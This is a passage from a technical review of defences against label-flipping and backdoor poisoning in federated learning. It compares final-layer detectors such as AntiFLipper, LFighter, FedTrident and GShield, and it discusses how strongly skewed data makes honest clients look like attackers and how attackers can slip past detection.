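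The backdoor defence in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) also treats suspicious rounds differently, using ordinary averaging in rounds it classifies as reliable and a more robust rule in the others. It keeps suspicious rounds out of the clients' stored histories, which should stop one bad round from distorting later comparisons.

### Early and late rounds

*Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* looks for outliers in the second round, before averaging makes the clients' weights more alike. In a test on vibration readings from machine bearings, a client with all its labels flipped stood out clearly in that round but less clearly later. The first round was too noisy because the model started from random weights.

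To reduce errors from chance, the method repeats the first two rounds five times and calls a client an outlier only if its distance from the others is in the top 10% in at least four repetitions. The client with flipped labels was in the top 10% in all five. When clients differed only in their class mixes or features, none was in the top 10% more than twice. Repetition would not protect an honest client that was much more unusual than the rest, because its data would be the same each time.

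The distances in this method cover every layer, so a final-layer score need not fade in the same way.

Like Tolpegin and colleagues, Mapakshi and colleagues found that late attacks do more lasting damage. They trained models on MNIST for ten rounds, with a quarter of the clients shifting every label to the next digit. The attackers were active in all rounds, the middle three or the last three. The table shows accuracy for four of the eight models, first without outlier detection and then with it:

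| Model | No attack | All rounds | Middle three | Last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.8% | 61.9% → 78.3% | 85.3% → 86.2% | 74.5% → 82.7% |
| Convolutional network | 94.5% | 88.1% → 92.6% | 93.9% → 94.3% | 75.6% → 87.9% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 94.6% | 92.4% → 92.7% | 94.3% → 93.6% | 91.6% → 86.1% |
| Recurrent network | 92.0% | 91.6% → 90.2% | 90.9% → 83.7% | 90.9% → 83.7% |

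The first two models recovered from the attack in the middle rounds but had no time to recover from the late attack. Detection helped these two models most when the attack did the most damage, but it made the recurrent network worse in every case. The detector used performance measures for each client, so these results don't cover detection from whole-model parameters or the final layer.

The figures with detection may also contain errors. For five models, accuracy under label flipping in all rounds is within 0.01 percentage points of accuracy under model poisoning in the middle rounds. Separate experiments with different attacks are unlikely to agree so closely. The comparison of attack times without detection does not have this problem.

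Any system that waits for several flags before excluding a client is vulnerable to late attacks. If the limit is six flags, an attacker who behaves honestly until the last five rounds cannot reach it. The server can reduce the harm only by dropping the poisoned updates, or giving them less weight, in the rounds when they arrive.

### When clients take part only sometimes

A client can collect flags only in rounds when the server selects it. When Rahman and colleagues selected a random half of the active clients each round, AntiFLipper still banned every attacker and no honest client. It banned the last attacker in round 34 on average, compared with round 15 when every client took part. The time more than doubled because at least one of the eight attackers will probably take part in fewer than half the rounds. The final model's accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 72.0% with all clients taking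 part.

LFighter, which evaluates each round separately, rejected 84% of the selected attackers and 13% of the selected honest clients over the last ten rounds of the same test. Its accuracy was 63.6%. AntiFLipper's rates are based on permanent bans at the end of training, so the two methods' detection rates are not directly comparable.

Bans take much longer when the server selects a smaller share of clients in each round. If it selects 10% at a time, an attacker collects six flags after about 60 rounds on average, even if the detector catches it every time it is selected. Han and colleagues suggest comparing a returning client's new model with the last one it sent, or with the latest global model if the client's last one is out of date. An attacker that appears only once has no history, so the server must rely on the evidence from that round.

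Bans also require the server to recognise clients when they return. FedTrident's vehicles use pseudonyms that let the server link each vehicle's updates from round to round without revealing its identity. If a banned client can register again under a new name, it starts with a clean record.

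## Honest clients whose unusual data looks like poisoning

An uneven class mix changes the same final-layer parameters as false labels do, and often changes them more.

### How the class mix changes the biases

As explained earlier, a client's average gradient for the bias of class c at the first training step is

$$g_c = \bar{p}_c - q_c$$

where p̄_c is the model's mean probability for the class and q_c is the class's share of the client's labels, true or false.

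The attacker from the earlier example has balanced data and relabels all its dogs as cats. With an untrained ten-class model, its bias gradient is +0.1 for dogs, −0.1 for cats and zero for the other classes. An honest client with 60% ships and an even mix of the other nine classes has a bias gradient of −0.5 for ships and about +0.06 for each of the others. The honest client's gradient is 3.7 times as long as the attacker's, so a detector that looks for large deviations in the biases would flag the honest client rather than the attacker.

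For an honest client, this trace is simply a description of its data. Chen and Vikalo (2023), in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling*, put it to use by choosing clients whose output-layer updates suggest balanced data. They derive the expected change in the biases over several passes through the data. For a single gradient, their result becomes

$$g_c = e_c - q_c \sum_j e_j$$

where e_c is the average probability that the model wrongly gives to class c on examples with other labels. It is 0.1 for an untrained ten-class model and falls as the model learns.

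The effect of an honest client's class mix on its gradients therefore shrinks as the model improves, while the effect of flipped labels does not. Suppose the model now gives the true class a probability of 0.91 and every other class 0.01. The ship client's gradient for the ship bias shrinks from −0.5 to −0.05. The attacker's gradients stay at +0.1 and −0.1, because the model still classifies the relabelled dogs as dogs.

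| Client | Length of bias gradient, untrained model | Length of bias gradient, accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, 60% ships | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Attacker, dogs relabelled as cats | 0.14 | 0.14 |

This should make detection easier late in training, but only if the model becomes accurate, and strong skew makes that harder. In Rahman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, plain averaging reached only 57.6% accuracy at α = 0.1 even without attackers, so honest clients kept making large errors.

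### What the weights add

Unlike the biases, the weights can separate this attacker from an honest client with the same label counts (twice the usual number of cats and no dogs). How well they do so depends on which pictures each client labelled as cats. If the model is untrained and both clients' cats have the same average features, the clients' weight gradients differ by 0.09d in the cat row and by 0.01d in each of the other nine rows, where d is the difference between the average features of dogs and cats.

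If the earlier layers produce similar features for dogs and cats, d is small and the two updates are nearly the same. Dogs and cats look alike, as do the 7s and 1s used in many experiments on handwritten digits. An attacker could choose such a pair to stay hidden.

The server also rarely has an honest client with matching label counts for comparison. It usually compares the attacker with clients that hold different amounts of every class, and the resulting differences can be much larger than 0.09d. For example, the ship client moves its ship row strongly towards ship features.

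### Detection rates as skew increases

Rahman and colleagues measured how much this matters on CIFAR-10, with eight attackers among 20 clients and three runs per setting. The table compares LFighter with AntiFLipper's final-layer check used alone, which they tested only on skewed data.

| Data | LFighter, detection recall | LFighter, false-positive rate | Final-layer check, detection recall | Final-layer check, false-positive rate |
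|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 100% | 0% | – | – |
| α = 1 | 46% | 8% | 100% | 0% |
| α = 0.1 | 21% | 28% | 4% | 3% |

At α = 0.1, LFighter was more likely to reject an honest client than an attacker. Its rates correspond to rejecting five of the 24 attackers and ten of the 36 honest clients over the three runs. The final-layer check excluded one attacker and one honest client. The exact percentages are uncertain because these counts are small and LFighter's cover only the final round of each run, but the drop from perfect detection is too large to be due to chance.

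Neither method improved the global model much under strong skew. Accuracy was 41.6% with LFighter, 44.6% with the check and 43.8% with no defence, and it varied by around ten points between runs. At α = 1, accuracy was 59.0% with LFighter and 72.2% with the check.

Detection depends on the task as well as the skew. On MNIST at α = 1, LFighter still found 85% of the attackers and rejected no honest clients. Methods that compare whole models also got worse on CIFAR-10 as the data went from even to α = 1. FLAME's detection recall fell from 100% to 42%, and its false-positive rate rose from 8% to 17%. Multi-Krum's recall fell from 100% to 75%, and its false-positive rate rose from 17% to 33%.

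### How an adaptive cut-off trades false alarms for misses

The two final-layer methods fail differently. LFighter always rejects one of two clusters, so when the clusters reflect the mix of classes in each client's data, it rejects honest clients and still misses attackers. AntiFLipper's cut-off falls when honest clients differ more from one another, as in the earlier example with the median absolute deviation.

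An invented example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose attackers have similarities of around 0.1. When data is evenly distributed across clients, honest clients' similarities average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A cut-off three standard deviations below the average is 0.65, which excludes the attackers. When the data is strongly skewed, honest clients' similarities average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so the same rule lowers the cut-off to −0.35 and lets the attackers through.

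If the server had kept the cut-off at 0.65, it would have caught the attackers but also flagged about 84% of the honest clients, assuming a normal distribution. A cut-off of 0.1 would be a compromise, catching about half the attackers and flagging 12% of the honest clients. The adaptive rule instead keeps false alarms rare, but its recall falls sharply. The 3% false-positive rate at α = 0.1 is therefore not evidence that the check could tell honest clients from attackers.

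When skew is this strong, it may be better not to filter. Peng and colleagues prove that, against label poisoning, plain averaging is more robust than leading robust aggregation rules if the clients' data differ enough. False labels can move a client's gradient only a limited distance, and if 10% of clients are poisoned, the average moves by at most a tenth of that distance. A rule that suppresses outliers can cause a larger error by suppressing honest clients. In their experiments, LFighter also performed worse as the clients' data became more different.

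### Correcting for the class mix

At α = 0.1, one version of AntiFLipper banned an average of 18.3 out of 20 honest clients. That version judged clients only by raw reports of how often the global model agreed with their labels, so the bans were not a failure of final-layer detection.

The cause is again the class mix. Suppose the model correctly classifies 90% of ships and 50% of cats. An honest client with 80% ships and 20% cats reports an accuracy of 82%, while an equally honest client with the opposite mix reports 58%. At α = 0.5, using raw reports already excluded 16 of the 20 honest clients. The exclusions built up over successive rounds, probably because removing clients with difficult classes made the model worse at those classes, which lowered the scores of the remaining clients that held them.

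AntiFLipper corrects for this by comparing each client's accuracy with what its class mix would predict. Every client reports how many examples it has of each class and how many the model classified correctly. The server pools the reports to estimate the model's accuracy Â_k on each class k, giving more weight to trusted clients. If client j reports an overall accuracy a_j and a share q_jk of examples with label k, its residual is

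$$r_j = a_j - \sum_k q_{jk}\,\hat{A}_k$$

If the estimates are right, both honest clients in the example have a residual of zero. Suppose the client with 80% cats swaps its cat and ship labels. Its labels are then 80% ships, so the server computes an expected accuracy of 82%. The model's predictions match the false labels only when the model makes a mistake, perhaps 4% of the time, so the residual is −78 percentage points.

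The correction worked well when clients reported honestly. With no attackers and α = 0.1, the complete AntiFLipper excluded no honest clients. At α = 0.5, replacing raw reports with residuals raised accuracy from 40.7% to 66.5%. With 40% of clients malicious and α = 0.1, AntiFLipper found 23 of the 24 attackers over three runs and again excluded no honest clients. Attack success fell from 18.7% to 7.5%.

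The final-layer check contributed little to that last result. When the researchers removed it, the system found the same share of attackers and reached the same average accuracy, 49.1%. The check could detect attackers on its own at moderate skew, but at strong skew detection depended almost entirely on the accuracy reports.

Even the corrected score separated clients less clearly as skew increased. Over the first ten rounds, a randomly chosen attacker had a lower residual than a randomly chosen honest client 73% to 91% of the time at α = 1, depending on the run, but only 56% to 65% of the time at α = 0.1 (chance is 50%). In the two runs at α = 0.1 where AntiFLipper found every attacker, it also took longer, excluding the last one in round 70 on average, compared with round 15 at α = 1.

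One reason is that the estimates include the attackers' own reports. Suppose attackers hold 70% of the examples labelled "cat", and the model agrees with 5% of their labels but correctly classifies 50% of the honest clients' cats. If all clients are trusted equally, the pooled accuracy for cats is 18.5%. The attackers then fall only 13.5 points below the expected accuracy on these examples, instead of the 45 points they would fall below an estimate from honest clients alone.

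The correction has other costs:

- Each client must evaluate the global model before training, which added 6.8% to its training time. The report itself is only 84 bytes for ten classes.
- The server learns exactly how many examples of each class a client has. Biases already allow an estimate, but some clients may refuse to disclose the counts. Rahman and colleagues suggest hiding them with cryptography, a variant they have not built.
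- Without attackers at α = 0.1, accuracy averaged 54.3%, compared with 57.6% for an equal-weight average and 59.7% for one weighted by dataset size. No honest client was missing, so the researchers attribute the gap to the trust weights.
- The method depends on what clients report, and attackers can fake their reports.

### Comparing clients with similar data

Another approach compares updates only among clients with similar class mixes. *BoBa* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) estimates each client's mix from the gradients of the final layer's weights. For each class, the server adds up the gradients in that class's row and reverses the sign. If the features are never negative, as is common in image networks, the result tends to be highest for the classes with the most examples.

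The server then forms a group for each class from clients that seem to have enough examples of it. Most clients belong to several groups, and the groups vote on whether to trust them. To stop colluding attackers from dominating a group, the method limits the size of each group and the number of groups a client can join.

This grouping would come close to the ideal comparison for detecting label flipping, which is between two clients with the same label counts. An attacker who relabelled dogs as cats would join the group for cats, where its final-layer row for cats would stand out if dogs and cats had different features. However, Jiang and colleagues designed and tested the method for backdoors, so their results do not show how well it detects label flipping. A rare class also produces a small group, where a few attackers can be the majority.

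### Learning what honest updates look like

A server can also learn the normal range of honest updates before any attack begins. GShield, which Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper of the same name, starts with 5, 10 or 15 "safe rounds" in which it assumes that every client is honest. In each one, the server computes the cosine similarities between the clients' final-layer gradients and uses k-means to split the clients into two clusters. It records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities in the dominant cluster, then averages them over the safe rounds to get μ and σ. In later rounds it accepts client i only if

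$$\frac{\lvert s_i - \mu \rvert}{\sigma} \le z$$

where s_i is the client's similarity score and z is the cut-off.

The formula resembles AntiFLipper's check, but attackers cannot influence μ or σ if they arrive after the safe rounds. In the experiments, 50 clients held data with α = 0.5, half took part in each round, and 5% to 25% were malicious. On network-traffic records, with five safe rounds and 25% malicious clients, source-class recall was 76.8%, compared with at most 0.2% for four other defences. On Fashion-MNIST it was 92.3%, compared with 88.8% for the best alternative. With 15 safe rounds, the lead on Fashion-MNIST shrank to 0.3 points, although the attackers then had only 35 rounds to do damage.

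These results show that GShield can protect the source class under fairly strong skew, but Sameera and colleagues do not report what share of honest clients it wrongly flags. The overall scores stayed high, so the model probably did not lose whole classes. On the network-traffic data with five safe rounds, recall was 79.5% with 5% malicious clients and 88.4% with 10%. More attackers should do more harm, so random variation may be considerable.

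GShield's main drawback is that its first rounds must be free of attackers, which a server can't guarantee when anyone can join. The range it learns may also be too narrow, because even in those rounds it leaves out the smaller cluster, which may consist of honest clients with unusual data. Their updates then affect neither the global model nor σ, so GShield is more likely to reject them later. The range is also fixed, although similarities can change as the model trains. Sameera and colleagues leave updating it to future work.

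### Scoring each class with clean data

If the server has correctly labelled data of its own, it can test the clients' models directly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, calculate a score that gives more weight to classes on which the global model is weak:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_c A_{i,c}\,(1 - A_c)$$

Here A_{i,c} is the accuracy of client i's model on class c, and A_c is the global model's accuracy on that class. The server averages only the updates from the highest-scoring clients.

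In one example, the global model's accuracies on three classes are 24%, 55% and 57%, so the first class may be under attack. One client's model has accuracies of 71%, 82% and 65% on these classes, and another's has 41%, 80% and 97%. Both average about 73%, but the first client gets a score of 1.19 and the second 1.09, because the second client's model is much less accurate on the suspicious class.

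A client with many examples of a class that the global model hasn't learned gets a high score, whereas an outlier detector might reject it. An honest client with no examples of that class is at a disadvantage, because its model may do as badly on the class as an attacker's. Li and colleagues assume that clients have similar amounts and variety of data, which avoids the worst cases of this problem.

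The server needs a clean, balanced dataset equal to 5% of all the training data, or about 3,000 images for MNIST. Collecting that much data may be impossible when privacy is the reason for using federated learning. The server also needs the number of malicious clients.

A smaller clean dataset does not solve the problem if the server only uses it to compute a reference update. Rahman and colleagues tested FLTrust with 100 clean images on the server. FLTrust gives a client less weight the more its update differs in direction from one trained on the server's data. On CIFAR-10 at α = 1, it detected 92% of the attackers but also gave no weight to 44% of the honest clients. At α = 0.1, it detected 58% of the attackers and gave no weight to 53% of the honest clients. The server's update came from balanced data, so an honest client with skewed data could easily produce an update in a different direction.

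### What the model loses without unusual clients

Under strong skew, a few clients can hold most of the examples of a class. When 20 clients share a class at α = 0.1, two random images of that class come from the same client about 37% of the time, as they would if fewer than three clients held equal shares. At α = 1, the figure is 9.5%, equivalent to ten or eleven clients with equal shares. Excluding one or two honest clients at α = 0.1 can therefore remove most of what the model could learn about a class.

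For example, Li and colleagues gave 20 clients heavily skewed MNIST data and had five of them relabel 5s as 8s. The table shows the global model's accuracy on the attacked class, on two classes with unchanged labels, and overall. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter, and the trimmed mean averages each parameter after removing the highest and lowest values.

| Defence | 5s (attacked) | 8s | 9s | All digits |
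|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Median | 2% | 0% | 0% | 65.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 0% | 24% | 0% | 67.2% |
| FLTrust | 0% | 0% | 77% | 72.5% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 66% | 87% | 88% | 88.3% |

The first three defences failed to stop the attack, and the models trained with them lost most or all of their ability to recognise 8s and 9s. When the data was evenly divided, models trained with the same defences classified at least 78% of 8s and 83% of 9s correctly. Li and colleagues did not test plain averaging on the skewed data, but their own method averaged selected clients and its model could still recognise both digits, so skew alone does not explain the loss. All the rival defences in the table use whole updates, but a final-layer detector that excluded the same clients would lose the same information.

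Unusual pictures can cause the same problem as unusual labels. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) divided photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in CIFAR-10, among an attacker and ten honest clients. The attacker labelled its planes as trucks. Krum never selected an update from any of these clients, honest or malicious. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted one, but only when several honest clients with such photographs took part in the same round.

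In another test, Wang and colleagues gave an honest client 588 correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes in addition to its share of CIFAR-10. The Krum defence excluded both the attacker and this client, and the global model then did poorly on WOW Airlines planes. With no defence, the model learned to recognise them but also learned the attacker's backdoor. The client's class mix was unusual too. Its ordinary share was only about 556 images, so more than half of its data was airplanes.

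AntiFLipper's correction would not fully protect such a client. It assumes the global model is equally accurate on a given class for every client's pictures. If the model often fails to recognise a client's unusual airplanes, that client will score lower than expected even though its labels are correct.

*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues showing that common robust methods can filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, which particularly affects minority groups. The model then learns less from these groups, which may already be underrepresented in the data, and may serve them worse. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) adds that when clients are organisations or are paid to take part, a false accusation can damage their reputation, cost them income and exclude them from later projects.

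## Label-flipping attackers that the scores miss

A final-layer score detects an attacker only if the attacker's update differs clearly from honest updates and most of the updates in the comparison are honest. Label-flipping attackers can violate either condition, sometimes unintentionally.

### Flipping only some of the labels

The fewer labels an attacker flips, the closer its final-layer update stays to an honest one. Rahman and colleagues tested partial flips on CIFAR-10 at α = 1. Eight of 20 clients swapped labels between pairs of classes on a random half or quarter of their images, redrawn each round.

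| Labels flipped | LFighter, detection recall | LFighter, false-positive rate | AntiFLipper, detection recall | AntiFLipper, last attacker banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46% | 8% | 100% | Round 15 |
| Half | 46% | 8% | 100% | Round 24 |
| A quarter | 17% | 14% | 100% | Round 39 |

When attackers flipped a quarter of the labels, LFighter rejected four of the 24 attackers and five of the 36 honest clients over three runs, which is hardly better than choosing at random. It judges each round separately, so it can't combine weak evidence from several rounds. AntiFLipper adds up evidence over many rounds, so it only needs more rounds when the signal is weak. It excluded no honest clients in these tests. But it also used the clients' accuracy reports, and no partial-flip test used its final-layer check alone, so the results don't show that the final layer would have been enough.

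The attackers that LFighter missed did little damage. Without a defence, accuracy was 71.9% when attackers flipped half their labels and 73.6% when they flipped a quarter, but 44.2% when they flipped all of them. Accuracy with AntiFLipper was slightly lower than with no defence, at 71.3% for half and 72.1% for a quarter, because banning an attacker also discards its correctly labelled images. Detection reduced attack success only slightly, from 5.0% to 3.2% for half and from 3.7% to 3.2% for a quarter.

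Suppose all clients hold equal amounts of data and 40% of them are attackers. If each attacker flips half its labels, true labels still outnumber false ones by four to one in every class. If each flips all its labels, the ratio is only three to two.

### When a weak attack is dangerous

The total share of false labels is a poor measure of harm when the attackers concentrate on one class. In the dog-to-cat experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues, each attacker relabelled only its dog images, about a tenth of its data. The table compares those experiments with the ones above, assuming datasets of equal size.

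| Attack | False labels overall | False labels in an attacked class | Result without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of clients relabel all dogs | 2% | 20% | Recall for dogs falls by 25.4 points |
| 40% of clients relabel all dogs | 4% | 40% | Recall for dogs falls to zero |
| 40% of clients swap a quarter of all labels | 10% | 10% | Accuracy is 73.6% |
| 40% of clients swap half of all labels | 20% | 20% | Accuracy is 71.9% |

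The attack that left the model unable to recognize dogs used fewer than half as many false labels as the mildest partial flip. The concentration of false labels within a class explains only part of this, because the first and last rows of the table have the same share of false labels in an attacked class but very different results. The experiments also used different networks. Tolpegin and colleagues' attackers labeled none of their dog images correctly, and with only five clients in each round, attackers sometimes outnumbered honest clients.

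The partial flips covered all ten classes, so they don't show that a weak attack on a single class is harmless. A missed attacker matters most when one kind of error is dangerous, such as classifying a flooded road as dry.

Label flipping is also dangerous when the two classes do not look alike. Without poisoning, the model of Tolpegin and colleagues misclassified 200 of 1,000 test dogs as cats, but only 16 of 1,000 airplanes as birds. When 40% of clients were malicious and relabelled airplanes as birds, recall for airplanes still fell by 73 points, slightly more than the drop for dogs in the dog-to-cat attack.

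### When half the clients in a round are malicious

AntiFLipper's final-layer check compares each client with the median update. Suppose nine clients change the bias for the dog class. Five honest clients change it by 0.8 to 1.2, and four attackers change it by −1. The median is the fifth value in order, 0.8, which came from an honest client. If an attacker replaces one of the honest clients, the fifth value is −1. With five honest clients and five attackers, the median is −0.1, a value no client sent, because it is halfway between −1 and 0.8.

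Once attackers make up half of the clients in a round, the median is no longer guaranteed to lie between honest values. If it shifts close to the attackers' values, their updates look normal and the honest ones become the outliers, so the server can miss attackers and flag honest clients in the same round.

What counts is the share of attackers among the clients in the round, which can be much higher than their share of all clients. Take 20 clients with eight attackers, and a server that picks ten at random. The probability of picking five or more attackers is

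$$\frac{\sum_{k=5}^{8}\binom{8}{k}\binom{12}{10-k}}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{60{,}038}{184{,}756} \approx 0.325$$

Almost a third of such rounds therefore lack the guarantee, although only 40% of clients are malicious. AntiFLipper cannot ban any client before the eighth round, and there is a 94% probability that at least one of the first seven rounds lacks the guarantee.

Rahman and colleagues tested AntiFLipper under these conditions, with half the clients taking part, and it still banned every attacker and no honest client. The check can still work without the guarantee, and a few bad rounds rarely give an honest client six flags. The accuracy reports also help. The risk then falls quickly as bans begin. Once four attackers are gone, the server picks eight of the 16 remaining clients, and the probability that half of those picked are malicious is 3.8%.

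A server can also lower the risk by picking more clients. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, studied federated averaging with the plain average replaced by a rule that resists outliers. Such rules also need attackers to stay below half. If a share β of all clients is malicious, it is enough for the server to pick about

$$\frac{\ln\frac{4T}{1-p}}{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4\beta(1-\beta)}} + 2$$

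clients per round to keep attackers below half in all T rounds with probability p. For 500 rounds and a probability of 99%, this gives 26 clients at β = 10%, 57 at 20%, about 140 at 30% and about 600 at 40%. A server with fewer clients than that has to use all of them in every round.

The formula is conservative. When Allouah and colleagues trained a model on handwritten characters with 30 malicious clients out of 150, training failed if the server picked fewer than 30 clients per round, about half the number the formula gives.

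The chance that attackers exceed a defence's limit depends heavily on exactly where that limit lies. *FedVal* (2023), which proposes another defence, considers a server that picks 30 clients per round when 10% of clients are malicious, and that can tolerate up to 40% malicious clients in a round. Exceeding 40% takes 13 attackers, and the probability that this happens at least once in 1,000 rounds is about 0.2%. The published calculation instead uses nine or more attackers, which gives a probability of 87%.

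All these figures are for a server that picks clients at random from the whole population. In practice, a server can pick only from the clients available at the time. Google's keyboard app, for example, trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so malicious devices can be overrepresented when few honest ones qualify. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by giving each selected client a 60% to 90% chance of being malicious, as long as there were enough attackers to pick from. When at least 10% of all clients were malicious, source-class recall could fall by more than 20%. A round with three or four more attackers than the one before could lower recall by 40 to 60 points.

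Rules based on density depend less on an honest majority. In the FedTrident experiments, 30 of the 100 clients were malicious and the server picked 20 clients per round, so about 3% of rounds would have had at least ten attackers if nobody had been banned. FedTrident rejects the denser group whatever its size, so its decision does not reverse just because attackers make up half or more of a round. When Liu and Papadimitratos raised the malicious share from zero to 40%, attack success with the DeiT-Tiny network stayed below 8% on all three tasks. Without a defence, it reached 46% to 55%.

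### When attackers hold most of a class

Attackers can be a minority of all clients and still hold most of the examples of one class. To succeed, they only need to outweigh the honest clients on the class they attack, as the two false clients did in Fung and colleagues' opening experiment. FoolsGold requires at least one honest client for every class. Without one, the model has no correct examples of the class to learn from, and the server has no honest update to compare with the attackers' updates.

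Strong label skew makes such local majorities common. The Dirichlet distribution gives the probabilities for 20 clients with eight attackers, when each class is divided among the clients separately:

| Attackers' share of a given class | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 18% | 36% |
| More than 80% | Almost never | 12% |

At α = 0.1, the attackers can therefore expect to hold more than four fifths of about one class in ten.

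When most honest clients have few or no examples of the affected class, their updates push that class's row in the final layer away from the features of their own pictures but do little to oppose the false labels. The median row then mainly reflects clients that don't hold the class, and an honest client that does hold it may look as unusual as an attacker.

### Faked accuracy reports

Attackers can fake the accuracy reports that AntiFLipper relies on by training on false labels but reporting results for the true ones. Rahman and colleagues tested this with 40% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10:

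| Evidence used | Attackers found, α = 1 | Attackers found, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer check alone | 100% | 4% |
| Faked reports alone, corrected for class mix | 62% | 0% |
| Both, with faked reports | 100% | 4% |
| Both, with honest reports | 100% | 96% |

Under moderate skew, a false report does not help an attacker evade the final-layer check, because the check depends on how the client changed the model, which the report does not alter. The combined system banned the last attacker by round 13 on average and excluded no honest client.

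Faked reports can reveal attackers, but only after the first round. In the first round, the global model has not yet learned from the false labels, so an attacker's report looks just like that of an honest client with similar data. In later rounds, the global model has trained on the attackers' pictures with the wrong labels and tends to misclassify them. An attacker that truthfully reports its accuracy on the true labels therefore reports a slightly lower value than honest clients do.

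Under strong skew, AntiFLipper found one of 24 attackers over three runs when they faked their reports, compared with 23 when they didn't. With the faked reports, it also banned two of 36 honest clients, and accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 43.8% without a defence.

Both kinds of evidence fail here because a few clients hold most of each class. Honest final-layer updates vary too widely for the outlier check to work, and the attackers' reports lower the expected accuracy for the classes they hold. If one client holds every example of a class, the expected accuracy for that class is whatever the client reports, so it can never report less than expected.

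The correction even removed evidence that was present in the raw reports. In a randomly chosen pair of one attacker and one honest client, the attacker had the lower raw accuracy 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the run. After the correction, it had the lower score only 46% to 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Yet the server can't go back to raw reports, because they led it to ban nearly all the honest clients under the same skew. Rahman and colleagues suggest leaving a client's own report out of the estimate used to judge it, or estimating each class's accuracy in a way that resists outliers, but they have tested neither. Leaving out one report would not help much if several attackers shared the class.

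### Goals that change during training

FedTrident chooses the two suspicious rows again in every round, so it can follow attackers who move on to another class. A detector that kept watching only the first two classes it found under attack would miss them. Liu and Papadimitratos tested FedTrident on attackers who changed their target class after ten of 60 rounds. In the road-friction task, the attackers first relabelled water as wet, which looks similar, and then as dry.

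The table gives averages over the three road tasks for one network, EfficientNet-B1, with fixed and changing goals:

| Defence | Source-class recall, fixed | Source-class recall, changing | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 45.4% | 29.2% | 32.7% |
| DEFEND | 80.8% | 69.4% | 5.6% | 9.9% |
| FedTrident | 83.1% | 81.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |

The change of goal barely affected FedTrident, but DEFEND's recall fell by 11 points. The two systems differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part of FedTrident explains the difference.

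This was also a mild test of changing goals, because the attackers switched only once, early and all together, and in the friction task they kept the same source class. They still shared one goal at any moment, so they could form the dense group that FedTrident is designed to detect. Attackers with several different goals in the same round would be a harder test. The description of the road-material task is unclear, because gravel is given as the temporary target but is the source class in the fixed attack.

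AntiFLipper's flags would remain if an attacker changed its goal, because they are not tied to a particular class. Tolpegin and colleagues' plots are more vulnerable to such a change, since each one collects updates over many rounds for a single suspected source class.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

An attacker who can only edit labels has little control over the resulting update. To adapt to a detector, the attacker usually also needs control of the training software or the returned parameters, and the attack then loses the simplicity that makes label flipping attractive.

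Fung and colleagues tested attackers who knew how FoolsGold worked. FoolsGold looks for clients whose updates resemble each other (so it has little evidence against a lone attacker), and these attackers therefore tried to make their updates less alike. On MNIST digits, they succeeded when FoolsGold compared all the parameters of the model, which had only a final layer. They failed when it compared only the parameters with the most influence on the model's answers, fewer than 10% of the total, because disguising those parameters would have weakened the attack. When it compared only 1%, honest clients began to look like colluders.

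Other attackers held back poisoned updates whenever they would have looked too similar. This could work, but it reduced each false client's influence, so the attack needed more of them. At a very cautious setting, it took at least ten false clients for every honest client holding the attacked class. Without a defence, the false clients would only have had to outnumber those honest clients. An attacker also can't easily work out how many false clients it needs, because it doesn't know how many honest clients there are or what data they hold. But this uncertainty offers little protection if the attacker can register more false clients for free.

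Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade AntiFLipper's check, even under moderate skew, by keeping its final-layer update close to the median. They did not test this, or attackers who coordinate. The perfect detection rates at α = 1 therefore apply to attackers who do not try to disguise their updates.

The more closely the honest clients agree, the more such an attacker has to limit its attack. In the earlier invented round where they agreed closely, the cut-off was a cosine similarity of 0.69, so an attacker would have had to stay within about 46 degrees of the median update. Much of its update would then have supported honest training, although the rest could still have done harm. In the round where honest similarities were widely spread, the cut-off was below −1, so an attacker could have passed without any disguise.

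## Backdoors and other attacks that leave little trace in the final layer

A backdoor attacker usually changes the final layer less than an attacker who relabels a whole class, because the backdoor attacker relabels only the examples that contain the trigger. Part of the change can also occur in earlier layers instead of the final one.

### How earlier layers can carry a backdoor

Suppose a classifier has two features. Dog pictures have the features (2, 0) and cat pictures have (0, 2). The final layer's row for dogs is (2, 0) and its row for cats is (0, 2), so a dog picture scores 4 as a dog and 0 as a cat. An attacker trains the model on pictures of dogs with a white square in the corner, labelled as cats. The model could learn this by changing the cat row to respond to the square, or by changing the earlier layers to produce the features (0, 2) for any picture with the square. In the second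 case, the final layer would give "cat" a probability of 98% without any change to its own parameters.

In practice, training changes all the layers at once, so some trace usually remains in the final layer. The size of the trace depends on how many labels the attacker changes. Suppose a client with balanced data from ten classes adds the square to half its dogs and relabels those as cats. This makes 5% of its labels false. With an untrained model, the client's bias gradient at the first step is 0.05 for dogs and −0.05 for cats, the same as for an honest client with 5% dogs and 15% cats. Honest clients often differ by that much even under moderate skew.

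The trace in the final layer can also fade as the attack succeeds. Honest clients rarely hold pictures with an artificial trigger, so their training counteracts a backdoor less directly than it counteracts label flipping. Once the global model has learned the backdoor, the attackers' training on their poisoned pictures produces only small errors, and therefore small final-layer gradients.

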